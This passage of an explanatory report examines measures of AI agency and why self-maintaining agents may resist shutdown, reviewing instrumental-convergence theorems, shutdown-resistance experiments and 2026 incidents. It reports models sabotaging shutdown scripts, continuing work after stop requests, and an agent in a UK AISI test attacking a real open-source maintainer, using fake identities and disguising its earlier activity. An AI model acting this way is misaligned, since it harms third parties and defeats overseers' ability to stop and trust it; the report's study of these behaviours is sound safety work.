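Empowerment is somewhat related to self-maintenance, because a dead organism can't act. Salge and colleagues therefore treat a fall to zero in empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death. In a toy model from *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), empowerment collapses at about the point where noise and demanding repairs stop the system from maintaining itself. But a system can have a lot of empowerment without maintaining itself. A robot whose owner charges it every night may have as many options as one that finds its own power.

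### Estimates for language model agents

The only published estimates for language model agents appear to come from Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They measured what they call effective empowerment, which is the average of

*log [ P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state) ]*

over the agent's own choices. There is no maximum in this formula, so it measures the influence an agent exerts when it behaves as it normally does. An agent that always took the same action in a given situation would score zero, however many other things it could do. The researchers therefore gave the agents many different goals to get varied behaviour, although the calculation itself does not use the goals.

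Counting which states follow which actions works badly with text, because many different sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues instead trained neural networks to pick out a text that came later in a run from among texts from other runs. The networks did this both with and without the agent's action as input, and the difference between the two results gives an estimate of how much the action mattered. In two small games where the researchers could also calculate the values directly, the estimates ranked states nearly correctly, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

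| Setting | Comparison | Estimated effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with movable boxes | With and without step-by-step reasoning | 0.19 and 0.01 bits |
| Tower of Hanoi puzzle | With and without step-by-step reasoning | 0.29 and 0.09 bits |
| Tower of Hanoi puzzle | With no memory and with the last three steps | About 0.3 and 0.4 bits |
| Airline customer service | Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters | 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 |
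| Administration site of an online shop | Typing valid and invalid login details | 0.268 and −0.094 bits |

The last row comes from a test in which the username and password were on a hidden page of the site. The estimated influence rose sharply when an agent entered valid login details, because it could then reach much more of the site. (The negative value is an artefact of the approximation.) Nobody had specified that logging in was important, so a similar method might help monitor agents for steps that give them more access than intended.

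The method also gave some misleading scores. In a retail customer service test, all three Qwen models completed only 3% to 7% of the tasks, and the smaller ones scored higher than the larger ones because they invented invalid commands and the method counted the varied error messages as influence. In another test, on a copy of Reddit, a Qwen model got a fairly high score while failing at its tasks, because in 40% of runs it left the test site for external websites such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as a case where the score failed to predict ability. But the high score seems right as a measure of reach, since the agent had left the test environment.

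These models, which also included GPT-4o and o3, are much weaker than today's, so the numbers are weak evidence about current agents. Even for a current agent, a low score could mean either that it has few options or that it has many and rarely uses them. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a password needs to know what the agent could do with it, which is closer to the original definition.

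### How much a system determines itself

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed a measure of how far a system, as opposed to its surroundings, determines its own next state. If *X* is the system and *Y* its environment, the measure is

*A = I(Xₜ₊₁ ; Xₜ | Yₜ, Yₜ₋₁, …)*

This is the number of bits of information that the system's current state adds about its next state, for an observer who already knows the environment's history. A lamp that a light sensor switches on in the dark scores zero, because the brightness outside already determines whether the lamp will be on. A lamp that blinks on and off scores 1 bit, as long as the observer doesn't know beforehand which half of the cycle it is in. A high score therefore shows that a system is independent of its surroundings, but it is hardly evidence that the system is an agent.

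The measure works well when a system can't influence its environment. When each influences the other, it is unclear which one produced a correlation between them. Suppose a language model picks one of two plans at random, writes its choice in a file and reads the file at the next call. If the file counts as part of the environment, the model scores 0 bits, because the plan can be read from the environment's history. Counting the file as part of the system raises the score to 1 bit, although neither the model nor the file has changed. Bertschinger and colleagues also define a causal version, which uses the known connections between the parts to work out what would happen if someone set their states directly. This version can show what influences what, but someone still has to decide whether the file belongs to the system or the environment.

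In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared this measure with many others on the same simulated agents. Each agent had a neural network with at most four hidden units and had to follow a path marked with symbols for left and right turns. The symbols' meaning was fixed in the easiest version of the task but changed from trial to trial in two harder versions, so an agent had to discover and remember it or find a slower workaround. Albantakis ran 150 simulations of evolution, 50 for each version, and kept the 97 agents that completed every path.

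Bertschinger and colleagues' original measure was near 0 bits for the easy task and about 1 bit for the harder ones, and it differed little between agents on the same task. In the task version with two changing symbols, the extra bit probably recorded which symbol meant "right". The causal version of the measure, which is calculated over every state the network could be in, varied considerably between agents that had solved the same task, because they had evolved different wiring. Another measure of how much an agent's hidden units caused its movements did not correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy.

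Albantakis concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour can differ widely in autonomy, which is a good reason not to infer autonomy from success at a task. An autonomy score is also a limited guide to danger, since an agent with a low score may do exactly the same things as one with a high score. The causal measures also require a complete table of how each state of the network leads to the next, which is feasible for a few on-off units but not for a language model.

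The 1 bit of memory may not count as autonomy, since the agent got it from the environment. Albantakis notes that the score might fall to zero if the calculation included more of what the agent had sensed in the past. But she argues against ignoring memory altogether, because it lets an agent respond to more than what it currently senses.

### Kapelko's single score

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposes to combine empowerment with curiosity in one score for agency. The ideal agent minimises the sum

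*α × curiosity + β × empowerment + γ × the goals of any inner optimizers*

where *α*, *β* and *γ* are weights. To score a real system, one finds a reward function that its behaviour would maximise, puts this in a standard form and measures its distance from the reward function of the ideal agent. The smaller the distance, the more agentic the system.

The empowerment term in the sum has the wrong sign. Kapelko defines empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues do, and says that an agent seeks as much of it as possible, but the ideal agent minimises the sum. The robot on the grid would then choose the corner, with 1.58 bits, over the open floor, with 2 bits, and its best position would be walled in on every side, with 0 bits. Putting a minus sign before the empowerment term would fix this. The curiosity term has a similar problem, because the paper describes curiosity both as minimising prediction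 errors and as seeking out situations where predictions fail.

Even with the signs corrected, the score would depend on weights that the paper does not set and on a reward function that behaviour alone does not determine. The sum also has no term for staying in existence, although Kapelko presents it as an account of self-sustaining agents.

The paper reports no experiment. The "empirical evidence" mentioned in its abstract is a table that assigns six instrumental goals, which are things worth pursuing for the sake of many other goals, to curiosity, empowerment or both. Self-preservation, for example, is assigned to both. Kapelko also expects agency to emerge spontaneously in large models, partly because the sum is supposedly smooth and convex, and so easy to optimise. But Kapelko argues only that the sum is smooth, and that argument is doubtful because taking a maximum can create corners.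 For example, the larger of *x* and −*x* has a corner at zero. As it stands, we can't use the proposal to measure how agentic any real system is.

### Weights, copy, scaffold or company

All these measures need a boundary before anyone can calculate them. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, there are at least four places to draw it:

| Boundary around | What comes out | What the boundary encloses |
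|---|---|---|
| The weights in storage | Nothing | Data |
| One running copy of the model | Text | Something close to a tool |
| The model and its scaffold | Commands that change files | An agent |
| The company that runs the model | Products, payments and new models | An agent with people inside it |

Most of these can change independently. Stopping one running copy leaves the weights and the other copies unchanged. Changing the scaffold can give the same weights much more reach. In Song and colleagues' login test, GPT-4o got into the site in 137 of 182 runs when its scaffold let it remember one previous step, but it never got in without this memory.

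A person can play the same part as a scaffold. Suppose a program recommends buying or selling a share and later sees which trade its user made. If the user always follows the advice, the program's empowerment is 1 bit, the same as if it placed the trades itself. If the user follows the advice 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, the empowerment is 0.53 bits. If the user ignores the advice, it is zero. The program is a tool in all three cases because it only reports. But if the system's boundary also includes a user who approves everything, the whole system is an agent, and the program makes the agent's choices.

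Miehling and colleagues draw an even wider boundary. They describe an "agentic system" as people, AI agents and their environment interacting. This boundary is useful for studying what several agents and their users do together, but it is too wide for working out how much one agent contributed.

### Markov blankets

It would be convenient if mathematics could find the right boundary for us. The best-known attempt uses Markov blankets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with probabilities. A blanket is a set of variables that screens off what is inside it from what is outside. Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside:

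*p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)*

For a language model in a scaffold, the blanket might consist of the prompts it receives and the text it produces. A file on the user's computer can affect the model only through a prompt, and the model can affect the file only through its output. Given all this text, the file's contents reveal nothing more about the model's internal activity. (This treats the weights as fixed, since otherwise what the model learned in training would also connect the inside with the outside.)

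The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a much larger role in his free energy principle, a theory of how living things and other organised systems persist. He divides a blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. He argues that, under further conditions, the inside of a system with such a blanket can be understood as if it were forming beliefs about the world. In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues argue that every living system has a blanket, and that smaller blankets combine into larger ones, from single cells up to whole people.

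Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, object that this confuses a map with the territory. Pearl's blankets are part of a scientist's model, while Friston's are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. Their main example is Friston's simulation of a "primordial soup" of particles, in which a blanket seems to form around a group of particles, much like a cell membrane. Friston picked the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and traced which others were linked to them. He counted electrochemical forces as links but not the other forces in the simulation, and a different threshold for what counts as a link would have produced a different network. The boundary therefore depended partly on the modeller's choices.

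*The empire strikes back* (2021), a reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that the two kinds of blanket are one idea in different mathematical settings, and that scientists can use blankets without claiming that they are real parts of the world. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it abandons the idea that blankets could settle where a system really ends. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) found that two published definitions of a blanket are independent of each other, and that an early argument from blankets to beliefs fails under both.

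*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, October 2026) tested the idea on simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete for food and die. If the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge were a blanket, the concentrations inside and outside would be unrelated once the flow was known. In about 96,000 observations, the mutual information between the two concentrations was about 0.11 bits. Taking the flow into account raised it to 0.19 bits instead of lowering it to zero, because the flow depends on the difference between inside and outside. If we know that the difference is 3 and the inside is at 10, we know that the outside is at 7. Using the concentration at the edge instead of the flow lowered the mutual information, but only to 0.09 bits.

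A band around the spot, about as thick as the spot's radius, did screen the inside from everything beyond it. Pearson points out that any field with only short-range effects would do this, so the screening is not evidence that the spots are inferring anything. The test used average concentrations and particular choices of blanket, so some other division of the chemicals might still work. But the test shows that a system can look like an organism without having a blanket at its visible edge.

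Moving boundaries are another difficulty. A comment under *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a post about using blankets to protect people from AI, notes that when a grasshopper jumps, different parts of space make up its boundary. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the objections to an earlier focus on static blankets and develops a method for blankets that move and change.

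These problems are less severe for software, because engineers build it with clear inputs and outputs. But software can have more than one blanket. Prompts and replies screen off the model, while commands and their results screen off the model together with its scaffold. Both blankets satisfy the definition, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one encloses "the AI".

### Choosing a frame

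Abel and colleagues hold that agency depends on the observer's commitments, partly because the observer can choose where to draw the system's boundary. They call a full set of these commitments, including a boundary and a standard for what counts as adapting, a reference frame.

The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of a movable boundary. When a person holds a stick, we can treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. In a learning program, the boundary could enclose the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and moving it can change quantities such as the best possible policy. Whether a system adapts also depends on the standard we use. A language model with frozen weights never adapts by one standard, but by another it adapts whenever a new prompt changes its answer.

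*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of an objective feature of the system. It proposes to look for agency in how a system processes information. But we have to decide what counts as the system before we can examine its processing, as the example of the model and its file shows.

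A measurement can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. Similarly, the model scores 0 bits of autonomy without its file and 1 bit with it, and both scores are correct.

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. For judging what an AI system might do, it is sensible to draw the boundary around everything that runs between one human decision and the next. If a programmer reads each command before it runs, that boundary contains little more than the model and the software that displays its suggestions. If the programmer switches on automatic approval, the boundary also contains the software that carries out the commands and every file and account those commands can reach without anyone's permission.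 The model's weights are the same in both cases, so a safety test of its text alone would miss the difference.

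## Why would a self-maintaining agent be more dangerous than a tool?

An agent's reach limits how much damage it can do in an hour. If it also keeps itself running, it may have many more hours in which to do damage, because people can no longer rely on switching it off. AI systems might become self-maintaining in two separate ways. A capable planner with almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Machines that gathered their own energy and built copies of themselves could also spread as weeds do, without any planning and however unintelligent they were.

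The argument about planners is stronger. But an AI system can do serious damage without trying to keep itself running, as an incident in July 2026 showed.

### Staying on as a means to an end

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some things are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom called these convergent instrumental goals and expected many intelligent agents to pursue them. Self-preservation is the most obvious example. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own existence.

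Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists other things that researchers have put in this category, including resources, information, better reasoning and keeping one's current goals. Tarsney suggests that many or all of these can count as forms of power, since each makes an agent more able to achieve whatever it wants. For example, if an agent wants many paperclips and someone reprograms it to want few, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so the agent has a reason to resist retraining as well as shutdown.

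The robot stays on in order to complete its task, whereas a bacterium's survival is not a means to some further task. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid the off switch only until it has delivered the coffee, unless its goal also covers tomorrow's coffee.

### Nine outcomes against one

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem. It describes an environment as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward function that gives each state a number. In its result about shutdown, the best policy is the one with the highest average reward in the long run.

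Take an environment with ten possible final states, in which the agent stays for good once it arrives. One of them is shutdown. If the agent stays on, it can choose any of the other nine. Someone draws a reward for each state independently from the same continuous distribution, so there are practically never any ties. The highest reward is then equally likely to belong to any of the ten states:

*P(the best policy avoids shutdown) = 9/10 = 90%*

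The calculation doesn't assume that being switched on is good. Shutdown is as likely to have a high reward as any other state, but there are nine other states, so at least one of them usually has a higher reward. With 99 alternatives, this would happen 99% of the time.

The theorem covers every way of assigning any set of rewards to the states, so it doesn't require random draws. Whenever an assignment makes shutdown the best state, swapping shutdown's reward with that of one particular other state gives an assignment that makes staying on best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so staying on must be best in at least half of all cases. For ten states with different rewards, direct counting gives 90%. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guarantee from a half to three quarters in another toy environment.

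Turner and colleagues apply their result to the video game Pac-Man. The game ends if a ghost catches the player's character, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's normal score.

They also define an agent's power as how well it could do on average over many reward functions. If every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, an agent stuck in shutdown gets 0.5 on average, while one that can pick the best of nine states gets 0.9. Empowerment is also higher for the agent that stays on, at 3.2 bits compared with 0, but it counts only the distinguishable outcomes and not their value to the agent.

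These results depend on the agent looking far ahead. An agent that cares only about its next state would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for the one state that follows if it stays on. With random rewards, it would accept shutdown half the time.

### Are trained goals like random draws?

Developers usually try to specify good rewards rather than random ones, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose developers give shutdown a reward of 0.95, while the other nine rewards are still random numbers between 0 and 1. The best policy accepts shutdown whenever all nine are below 0.95, which happens with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%. With 99 alternatives, the probability falls to 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6%. So developers can counteract the effect, but a high reward for shutdown may not be enough if the agent has many options.

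Another reply is that training only partly determines an agent's goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites 2023 work by Krakovna and Kramar, who consider all the goals compatible with an agent's training and argue that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Training may have settled how the agent ranks familiar outcomes but not unfamiliar ones, so there can again be many possible rankings that place some alternative above shutdown. This reply is good when the situation really is new, but weaker if developers have trained the agent to accept shutdown in many different settings.

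A trained agent may also not be maximising reward. *The Veto Variable* notes that Turner, the theorem's lead author, has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. An agent that earned rewards for stopping on request might simply have learned to stop, without comparing the futures that stopping rules out. The theorem is about ideal policies in environments with finitely many states, and experiments are needed to find out whether a real system treats shutdown as something to avoid.

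In 2024, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that agents' goals are random, and still found less convergence than Bostrom did. In his analysis, rational agents with random desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve their desires, and that give them more options later. He did not find a general tendency towards self-preservation or gathering resources.

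The ten-state example helps explain how he and Turner and colleagues can both be right. Random rewards usually favour staying on there because it lets the agent choose among nine states. If staying on led to a single state that the agent couldn't influence, random rewards would favour it only half the time. Survival is therefore useful mainly to agents that can influence what happens afterwards, but this probably includes most of the agents companies want to sell.

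Tarsney defends a limited version of the original claim. He also starts from complete ignorance of an agent's goals, and he proves that power is, in a precise sense, useful for most of them. But he proves that this often doesn't predict what an agent will do, because many pairs of options can't be ranked by power. For example, one plan might give an agent control of a port and another control of a power station, and which is more useful depends on what the agent wants. Power is a better predictor for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, because an option from which it could bring about any outcome is at least as good as every other option, whatever its goal.

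### From useful to catastrophic

Even if power is useful to an agent, the agent might not pursue it at other people's expense. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He separates three claims that are easy to confuse: power is useful for many goals, many agents will pursue it, and they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the last would make power-seeking an existential risk, and he argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

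A rough calculation supports Thorstad's argument. If a plan is worth 10 points to an agent's task and does 1,000 points of harm, the agent will go ahead only if it gives harm less than 1% of its proper weight, so slightly wrong values wouldn't be enough to make it do so. But if the plan does only 20 points of harm, the agent will go ahead if it gives harm less than half its proper weight. The argument is therefore more reassuring about catastrophes than about ordinary damage.

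Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one of his examples, developers rewarded an agent for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He thinks such mistakes are less likely in language models, which can explain why collecting keys is pointless. But the language model in Arghal and colleagues' mazes sometimes fetched useless keys too.

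He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it said no. This is good evidence that the model could tell right from wrong in that case, but much weaker evidence about what a model does in the middle of a long, difficult task.

### Machines as invasive species

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) argues that researchers worry too much about intelligence, which doesn't motivate a system to do anything. He says the only free agents anyone has observed are living things, which act because they need energy to maintain themselves and reproduce. Bacteria had this need long before brains evolved, and he writes that they kill more people than smart bombs do.

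Hossaini fears the arrival of "biodigital agents", machines that take energy from their surroundings and produce their own replacements. They could be very simple. He cites a slime mould that solved a hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light, and a crude robot from 1998 with a small neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He argues that if such a robot could make its own replacements, it could do widespread harm without intelligence, as smallpox and zebra mussels have.

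If copies of these machines varied and passed on their differences, the ones that were easy to remove would disappear while the rest kept reproducing. The population would become harder to remove even if no machine in it planned to survive or understood what an off switch is.

Whether such machines spread would depend on how many working copies each one makes before it breaks or someone removes it. If the average is 1.1 copies, 1,000 machines become about 117,000 after 50 generations, but if it is 0.9, about five are left. Zebra mussels can average more than one copy because a lake supplies both their food and the material for their shells. A robot that runs on sunlight would still need processors and motors. Like Schwitzgebel's imagined robot, it would depend on factories for them, and people could close those factories.

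The comparison works better for software. A program can copy itself in seconds, and computers that can run it are common. But evolution also needs copies that differ and still work, and random changes to a program usually break it. Hossaini himself says that, as far as we know, computer viruses do not mutate spontaneously. A program could use a language model to make more useful changes to itself, but that would no longer be an example of harm without intelligence.

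His choice of smallpox is also a problem for his argument. Smallpox is a virus, and he excludes viruses from life because they can't process energy. Yet smallpox spread and did enormous harm without gathering its own energy, and malicious software could do the same on other people's computers.

This matters for the engineering standards Hossaini proposes. In his abstract he proposes prohibiting AI systems from harvesting energy directly from their environment, while in the body of the paper he writes of regulating it. Either rule would be easy to test, which is an advantage over rules about a machine's motives. But a strict ban would cover a harmless solar-powered weather station that uses AI, and would miss a program that copied itself between data centres and used electricity their owners had paid for.

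Hossaini also proposes energy audits of digital systems, as part of a search for unusual patterns of energy and information on the internet, which he compares to the search for radio signals from aliens. An audit could reveal a program that used far more power than anyone could account for, but a smaller program would be harder to find. A program running on 1,000 servers that each drew 500 watts would use 500 kilowatts, or 0.5% of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre. If it paid its bills, it would look like any other customer. Checking who is responsible for each running program would probably reveal more than checking how much electricity it uses.

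The analogy supports the modest conclusion that a self-copying system can be hard to remove even if it is simple. It gives little reason to expect such systems to arise by accident, and Hossaini offers no evidence that one has.

### Harm without self-maintenance

A tool without goals can still help someone who has bad ones. A program that finds weaknesses in a bank's software can give the same list to the bank's engineers and to a thief. Human review, which is the main protection a tool offers, doesn't help when the thief is the reviewer. The thief can also keep the crime going, for example by opening a new account after the provider closes the old one. If the developer has published the model's weights, the developer can't recall the copies others have saved.

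A thief who uses a tool still has to do most of the work, which limits how many banks one person can attack. An agent can take over that work, and it can also do damage that nobody asked for.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether AI agents could solve a security challenge in a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. One of those runs involved an OpenAI model. The other nine were among 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project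 and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused to approve the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

UK AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt suggested that there was no permitted solution, but the agent also broke the rules when it had the instructions it needed. It edited earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. These steps would have protected its plan but would not have helped keep the program itself running.

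No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack UK AISI's own systems, and the institute ended every run within an hour of the first alert. The test was not designed to check whether Mythos 5 would resist shutdown, so the results are only weak evidence that it wouldn't. They are much better evidence that an agent can do harmful things without trying to preserve itself.

Stopping the agents did not immediately undo what they had done. One had left accounts and instructions online. It did nothing to maintain them, but agents in later runs found and used them. GitHub, the platform that hosts the open-source project, helped UK AISI remove the material.

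*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's October report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the incident in a simulation to look for its cause. The researchers edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 such edits. When the notes explicitly told it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

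This is a problem for the kind of evidence Thorstad took from GPT-4o. Mythos 5 could give the right moral answer to a question and still do the opposite while working. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably reasoning towards conclusions that let it finish its task, but they say this motive is hard to analyse. Thorstad can correctly reply that none of this was anywhere near an attempt to disempower humanity.

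More than one model behaved this way. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 0% to 8%. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real environment. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so their lower rates may overstate how much safer they are.

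Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at why models stopped short of an attack. Some mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or outside the task, but Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same attitude would presumably overcome more of them.

Another serious case was an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it mainly to a research model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI first treated the intrusion mostly as a security failure, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

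### What each property adds

Acting, pursuing a goal and maintaining oneself each add a different risk to those of a system that only answers questions.

| What the system does | Main risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only answers questions | People misuse an answer, or it changes what they do | A forecast that starts a bank run |
| Acts on its environment | The damage happens before anyone can refuse | A command that deletes the only copy of a file |
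| Pursues a goal | It looks for ways around obstacles, including people | Mythos 5 in the July test |
| Maintains itself | The damage continues after people try to stop it | A harmful program that pays for its own server |

An agent's goals are the main reason it might resist shutdown, but how long it can keep running afterwards depends more on whether it can maintain itself. A model that blocks its own shutdown command will still stop when someone cuts the power, unless it has a copy elsewhere. A program that pays for its own server might stop at once when its owner asks. The worst case is a harmful agent that does not stop when people tell it to and does not need them to keep it running.

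For steady damage, a simple formula shows how much persistence matters:

*total damage = damage per hour × (hours until someone notices + hours until it stops)*

If an agent does £10,000 of damage an hour, and people notice after five hours and take another hour to stop it, the total is £60,000. If they need four weeks to stop it instead, the total is about £6.8 million. If the agent also copies itself, so that the number of agents doubles at the end of each week, the total is about £25 million.

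Persistence only multiplies the damage that a system's actions do. A solar-powered robot that safely sweeps a path for 30 years does no harm by lasting. And if an agent issues a command that destroys a hospital's only copy of its records, it makes little difference whether the agent is still running a minute later.

An ordinary chatbot eventually stops if nobody maintains it, so neglect works as a crude safeguard. A self-maintaining agent would keep running until someone found it and managed to stop it, which is a serious problem if people are slow to notice the damage or can't agree on what to do about it.

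People can remove this safeguard by relying on a system too much. Hossaini warns that our dependence on AI systems will be difficult to undo once they are in use. If a hospital can't work without a faulty AI system, its managers may keep the system running over doctors' objections. The harm would then continue even though the system does nothing to maintain itself.

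## Do today's AI systems protect and sustain themselves?

In tests, many language models sometimes obstruct their own shutdown or replacement. How often this happens depends heavily on the model and on how clear its instructions are. In many cases, the model seems to be protecting its task. There is little sign so far of a separate ability, supplying the money, power and hardware a system runs on. In 2026, researchers set up six agents that had to earn money for their own upkeep. The agents' only reported income in about twelve weeks was $5.

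### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research (2025) gave language models simple maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down before the model could finish. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that this fell to 7 of 100 when the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with that instruction every time.

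Some commenters blamed conflicting instructions, since a model that lets the computer shut down can't solve the remaining problems. Palisade therefore told the models to allow the shutdown even if they had not finished the task. Codex-mini, an OpenAI programming model, still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests.

In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind examined the same explanation. In their version, requesting the next problem triggered the shutdown, so a compliant model had to make that request. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition.

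| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The 7% non-compliance rate looks worse than it is, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted everything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance. Often the model just tried to submit its answers early or save its work. It also seems to have taken the shutdown message for part of the real challenge. Its reasoning raised that possibility in 89% of the runs where it had advance warning and still didn't comply.

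This is good evidence that unclear priorities caused most of the resistance in this setting. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting when they got the clearest instructions. But Chin reports that Grok 4 still interfered with the shutdown about 90% of the time after Palisade Research had strengthened the wording of the instructions. In February 2026, Palisade demonstrated shutdown resistance on a physical robot, and in simulated trials explicit instructions again reduced the behaviour but didn't end it.

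The evidence for a survival drive is mixed. When Palisade warned models that they would "never run again", all the models it tested resisted shutdown substantially more. But Gemini's compliance stayed at 100% when Rajamanoharan and Nanda told it that it would be wiped. A commenter under Palisade's post tried a prompt that gave the model credit for letting the shutdown happen, and found that a similar warning made no appreciable difference. A threat therefore seems to matter mainly when the model's instructions leave room for resistance. Palisade's researchers wrote in the comments that they mostly did not consider a survival drive a good explanation.

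The discussion under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post turned to whether a model's motive for resisting shutdown matters. One of the two researchers argued that a model that adopts whatever goal its user sets is a powerful and dangerous tool, while one that keeps its own goal from session to session is a dangerous agent. People could tell the first kind of model that accepting shutdown always comes first. A commenter replied that a model might work out in every new session that staying on helps its current task, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts, and that this would be about as risky as a goal that persists between sessions.

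The motive does affect which remedies work. But nobody can write an instruction for every way a model might protect its task, so instructions work best against the forms of resistance that people have thought of.

### Stopping in the middle of ordinary work

In the maths experiments, the shutdown notice was a strange event in an artificial setting. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) instead used records of agents doing programming and computer tasks, some from real developers' sessions. They cut each record off at ten different points, inserted a request to stop and let a model respond. With seven models, 150 tasks and six wordings of the request, this gave 63,000 tests.

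The researchers also gave the models a way to check a digital signature on the stop request. An attacker can hide a fake request in a file, and an agent that obeys it has also made a mistake.

With the signature check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the highest rate. The last column comes from separate runs without the check, in which the researchers planted 32 fake requests per model in data the agent would read.

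| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

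Fable 5 looks fairly disobedient without the check but perfectly obedient with it. It also ignored nearly every fake request, so much of its apparent resistance was probably caution about who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone who asked, so a low rate of resistance does not always mean that an agent is safer.

In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the responses that failed to stop came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubts about the sender don't explain every failure. The models often cited unfinished work. In one test, Kimi K3 received a notice that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop at once. It responded that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

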